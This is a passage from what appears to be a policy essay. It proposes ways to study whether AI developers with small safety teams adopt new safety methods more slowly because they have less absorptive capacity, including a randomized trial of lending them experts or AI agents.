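Developers with large safety teams also have more money and better engineers, so they may adopt everything faster. Comparing how quickly developers use different kinds of results would help separate these explanations. Suppose developers with large teams take two months to adopt a new training method and those with small teams take ten. If the first group also responds to incident reports five times as fast, the difference probably comes from general resources or from caring more about safety. If both groups respond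 to incident reports within two weeks, the case for absorptive capacity is much stronger.

The institute could then test whether temporary help is a cheaper substitute for a large safety team. For each new method, it could randomly choose half of the developers with small teams and either lend them an expert for a month or give them AI agents set up to adapt the method to their models. If these developers caught up with those that had large teams, temporary help would be enough for that kind of method. There are only a few leading developers, so the study would need to cover many methods over several years and include smaller companies. By then AI agents may be much better at research, so the institute should keep repeating the comparison.
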